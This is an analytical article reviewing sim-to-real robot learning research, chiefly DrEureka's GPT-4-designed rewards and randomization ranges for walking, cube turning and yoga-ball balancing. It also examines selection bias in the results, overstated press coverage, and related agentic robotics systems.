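In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained the policy using real data. They tested a 19 kg two-legged robot with a 15 kg load and, separately, on oiled ground. A policy trained on ranges that excluded these conditions failed every real trial. When the team widened the ranges to include them, the robot learned in simulation to walk in a deep crouch, which they counted as failure.

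Another approach used about 30 minutes of movement data from the real robot in each condition to adjust a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, then continued training the policy inside that network. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. Unlike DrEureka, this approach requires the robot to operate in the difficult conditions before it has a policy suited to them.

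A smaller adjustment can be enough when the original policy still partly works. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a Unitree Go2, a newer quadruped. They note that domain randomization would require engineers to specify the shoes' shape, mass and grip in advance. Instead, they kept the original policy fixed and trained a small add-on with about 3% as many parameters. Training took 30,000 time steps, or about ten minutes of walking at the robot's control rate.

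When commanded to walk backwards at 0.3 m/s, the real robot, wearing shoes, reached 0.10 m/s with the original policy and 0.25 m/s with the add-on. The add-on was rewarded only for following speed commands, because the original policy had already learned to walk stably. Even so, the fall rate dropped from 55% to 6% in simulations with four other kinds of footwear.

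## What the real robots did

In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues loaded each policy from the simulator onto the robot unchanged, without retraining it on hardware, then ran it and measured the result.

### Walking

On the 5-metre laboratory track, DrEureka's policies were faster and went farther than the human-designed baseline. The table gives means with standard deviations across trials and random seeds.

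| Reward and randomization ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m, maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed baseline | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |

The best configuration was 39% faster than the baseline and went 20% farther. The average configuration was 26% faster and went 11% farther. The paper's headline gains are 34% in speed and 20% in distance. The distance gain matches the best configuration's, but the speed gain falls between the best and the average. Since the paper reports these gains for "various real-world evaluation terrains", the speed figure is probably an average over the track and the other surfaces the team tried.

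The track was 5 m long, so no policy could have beaten the baseline's 4.17 m by more than 20%. The best policies reached the end in every run, which takes less than three seconds at 1.83 m/s. The baseline's distances varied widely, and since none could exceed 5 m, some of its runs must have stopped well short. If those runs were also slow, a few failures could account for much of the speed gap.

Ma and colleagues then compared DrEureka's best policy with the baseline on artificial turf in the lab, with socks on the robot's feet, and outdoors on an empty pavement. They report that DrEureka's policy matched or beat the baseline in all three settings. Socks reduce grip, yet the one walking configuration that the team published leaves out slippery floors. However, that may not be the configuration that performed best.

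### Turning a cube

In the 20 seconds allowed, the human-designed baseline turned the cube 3.24 radians, or about half a turn. DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, or about one and a half turns, and DrEureka's average was 4.67 radians. The best result is 2.9 times the baseline, or 190% more. The paper's results section correctly describes this as "nearly three times the rotation", but the introduction overstates it as "nearly 300% more".

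DrEureka's policies also held the cube for less time on average, 16.3 seconds, while the baseline and the best DrEureka policy held it for the full 20. For the average to be that low, the hand must have dropped the cube in at least 18% of runs. Ma and colleagues explain that the task leaves little room for error, so policies tend to do either very well or very badly. Someone who needed a reliable hand might prefer the baseline to a typical DrEureka policy, even though the baseline turned the cube less.

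The human-written reward stops increasing at the target speed of 0.25 radians per second, which would give 5 radians in 20 seconds, while GPT-4's reward keeps increasing above that speed. At the best policy's average of 0.47 radians per second, the rotation term in GPT-4's reward is about 0.45, compared with 0.25 at the target speed. Ma and colleagues write that the policy was not explicitly rewarded for turning faster than the target, but this is true only of the task score. The baseline turned at only 0.16 radians per second, so the cap in the human-written reward can't explain the whole difference in speed. DrEureka also randomized five parameters that the human design did not, including the cube's friction and bounciness. The team did not test the rewards and randomization ranges separately on the hand.

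### Choosing one policy out of 16

For each of these tasks, the team tried all 16 configurations on the robot to find the best one, because their simulation scores came from different physics settings. Testing every policy under the same simulated conditions would make the scores comparable, but a high score would still not guarantee that a policy worked on the robot. One gait from the search had scored well in simulation but fell over at the starting line.

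Picking the highest of 16 noisy results also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. If all 16 walking configurations were equally good, their results would differ only by luck. With individual policies varying by 0.25 m/s, averages over three seeds would vary by about 0.14 m/s, and the highest of 16 such averages would typically be around 1.9 m/s. The actual winner reached 1.83 m/s. This calculation is rough because speeds bunch up below the 2 m/s target, but the winner's lead over the other configurations could be mostly chance. The tests on turf, in socks and on the pavement are better evidence that the winning policy was good because they came after the selection, although the team did not test the other 15 configurations under those conditions.

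The average is therefore the better guide for an engineer who plans to generate one configuration and use it. That engineer could expect a 26% gain in walking speed and 44% more cube rotation, with some dropped cubes. An engineer able to test 16 configurations on hardware could reasonably hope for more. Ma and colleagues list the lack of a selection method as a limitation and suggest looking for ways to predict real-world performance from simulation.

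The paper uses the human-designed baseline to check that DrEureka could be useful, not to rank people against language models, since the two reach their designs by very different means. The average walking result is enough for that purpose. The human designers had presumably gone through trial and error too, so giving DrEureka 16 attempts isn't obviously unfair. But the paper's introduction leads with percentage gains over the human design, which readers naturally take as a ranking.

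### The yoga ball

In the third task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on a 34-inch (86 cm) yoga ball, with its torso more than a metre above the floor. The policy received no camera images, so it had to respond to the ball's movements using only readings from the robot's joints and orientation sensors. Ma and colleagues list the lack of vision as another limitation.

The team adapted a simulator that Yandong Ji and colleagues had built in 2023 to teach a Go1 to dribble a small football. The simulated ball was rigid, unlike the real one, but the motors were more realistic. The team simulated them with the football project's actuator model, a neural network that predicts the torques a real robot's motors will produce in response to a command. Ji and colleagues had trained it on logs from a real robot, so the yoga-ball policy benefited from real-world data, although none of it came from a robot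 on a yoga ball.

For the lab tests, the team wanted to tether the robot to a fixed point but had no stable pole, so a person held the end of the leash. The person kept it parallel to the ground to avoid holding the robot up. The ball could move within a radius of 1 metre. A horizontal leash can still pull sideways, which might sometimes help a robot that is drifting off the ball. The paper has no measurements of the force on the leash.

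The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation. Policies usually do worse on real hardware, as DrEureka's walking policy did before randomization. Ma and colleagues attribute the shorter simulated times to the wide range of physics and the disturbances in simulation, which may have made the simulated test harder than the lab.

Outdoors, the policy ran for more than four minutes, with what the paper calls "appropriate controls" to limit the robot's speed. The robot crossed grass, pavements, wooden bridges and changes in height. It stayed on when someone kicked the ball. It also stayed on while the ball was deflating, even though the ball in the simulator was rigid.

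These demonstrations show that the policy could work outside the lab, but not how often. Ma and colleagues don't report the number of outdoor attempts or an average time, and they don't describe the speed controls. They also don't make clear how they chose the policy. They used the same settings as for walking, which implies 16 configurations, but they give one result without saying whether it is the best or the average.

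The team had no human-designed baseline for this task and ran no ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of the method), so it's unclear how much GPT-4's reward, its ranges and the borrowed actuator model each contributed. A robotics researcher with the same simulator might have succeeded with a simple reward for staying on the ball and some hand-picked ranges. The team did show that DrEureka could produce a working policy for a new and difficult task without a person repeatedly revising the reward and ranges.

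### Press accounts

The yoga ball attracted much of the attention. New Atlas quoted a post by Jim Fan, an NVIDIA researcher and co-author of the paper: "No fine-tuning. Just works." This is accurate in that the policy had no further training after it left the simulator. The human-designed walking policy had also gone straight from simulation to the real world, although New Atlas called DrEureka the first of its kind for doing so.

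New Atlas also summed up the walking results as "Better than us", the kind of ranking that Ma and colleagues had played down. It explained the advantage by saying that people teach in small steps, while GPT can teach everything at once, which people are "simply not capable of doing". The paper's finding is narrower. GPT-4's walking reward worked without a curriculum of rising speeds, while the human-written one needed it. This doesn't rule out a person writing a reward that works without one.

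For the cube, VentureBeat dropped the word "nearly" and reported 300% more rotations, which would be four times the baseline.

 

VentureBeat also quoted the researchers as describing a pipeline with "minimal human intervention", while the paper's wording is "without human intervention". "Minimal" is closer to the truth, given how much people wrote into the prompts, task scores and search ranges.

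According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DrEureka uses GPT-4 to automate robot skill transfer*, the robot balanced for several minutes both indoors and outdoors. This claim follows the paper's introduction, but the only indoor time in the paper's results is an average of 15.4 seconds.

### Feedback from the robot

GPT-4 received no results from these tests, so it did not use them to revise the reward or the ranges. Ma and colleagues list the fixed ranges as a limitation and suggest adjusting them based on the policy's performance or real-world feedback. New Atlas reported that the researchers also wanted to give GPT video of what went wrong on the real robot.

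By 2026, several systems used a model to revise robot code after seeing the outcome, mostly for robot arms. Docca (2026) calls this approach "agentic robotics" in an NVIDIA blog post, *Practice Makes Precise*. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code rewrite a simulated arm's controller between attempts, using images of each failure, and reached 100% success on two tasks and 91% on a third. Li and colleagues describe similar work on hardware in a project called ACE-CaP-0. Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real arms, and the finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials with no model or person involved. For plugging in a charger, a program developed only in simulation failed every real trial, while one developed on the real arms with access to a simulator succeeded every time. In another system, AMP1, the model controls the arm during the task by sending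 Python commands and reacting to the results, and it succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials. Training with a reward is still preferable when the existing controls can't produce the movement a task needs, or when, as Kumar argues, training is feasible and peak performance matters most. Balancing on a ball is probably an example, because the robot can't hold still while a model works out what went wrong.

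The two approaches can also work together. In *ELEVATE*, Liu, Corcodel and Zhao (2026) gave a coding agent control of a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back. The agent first tries to repair its program for the task. If different programs keep running into the same physical limit, such as a rack that is too high, the agent writes a reward and trains a new controller in simulation. This is how the robot learned to brace its front feet against a wall and reach upwards. On the real robot, the resulting programs and controllers retrieved an object from a rack in 18 of 20 trials and moved one from the floor to a rack in 16 of 20. Liu and colleagues supplied the domain randomization themselves and, like the DrEureka team, did no training on the real robot.
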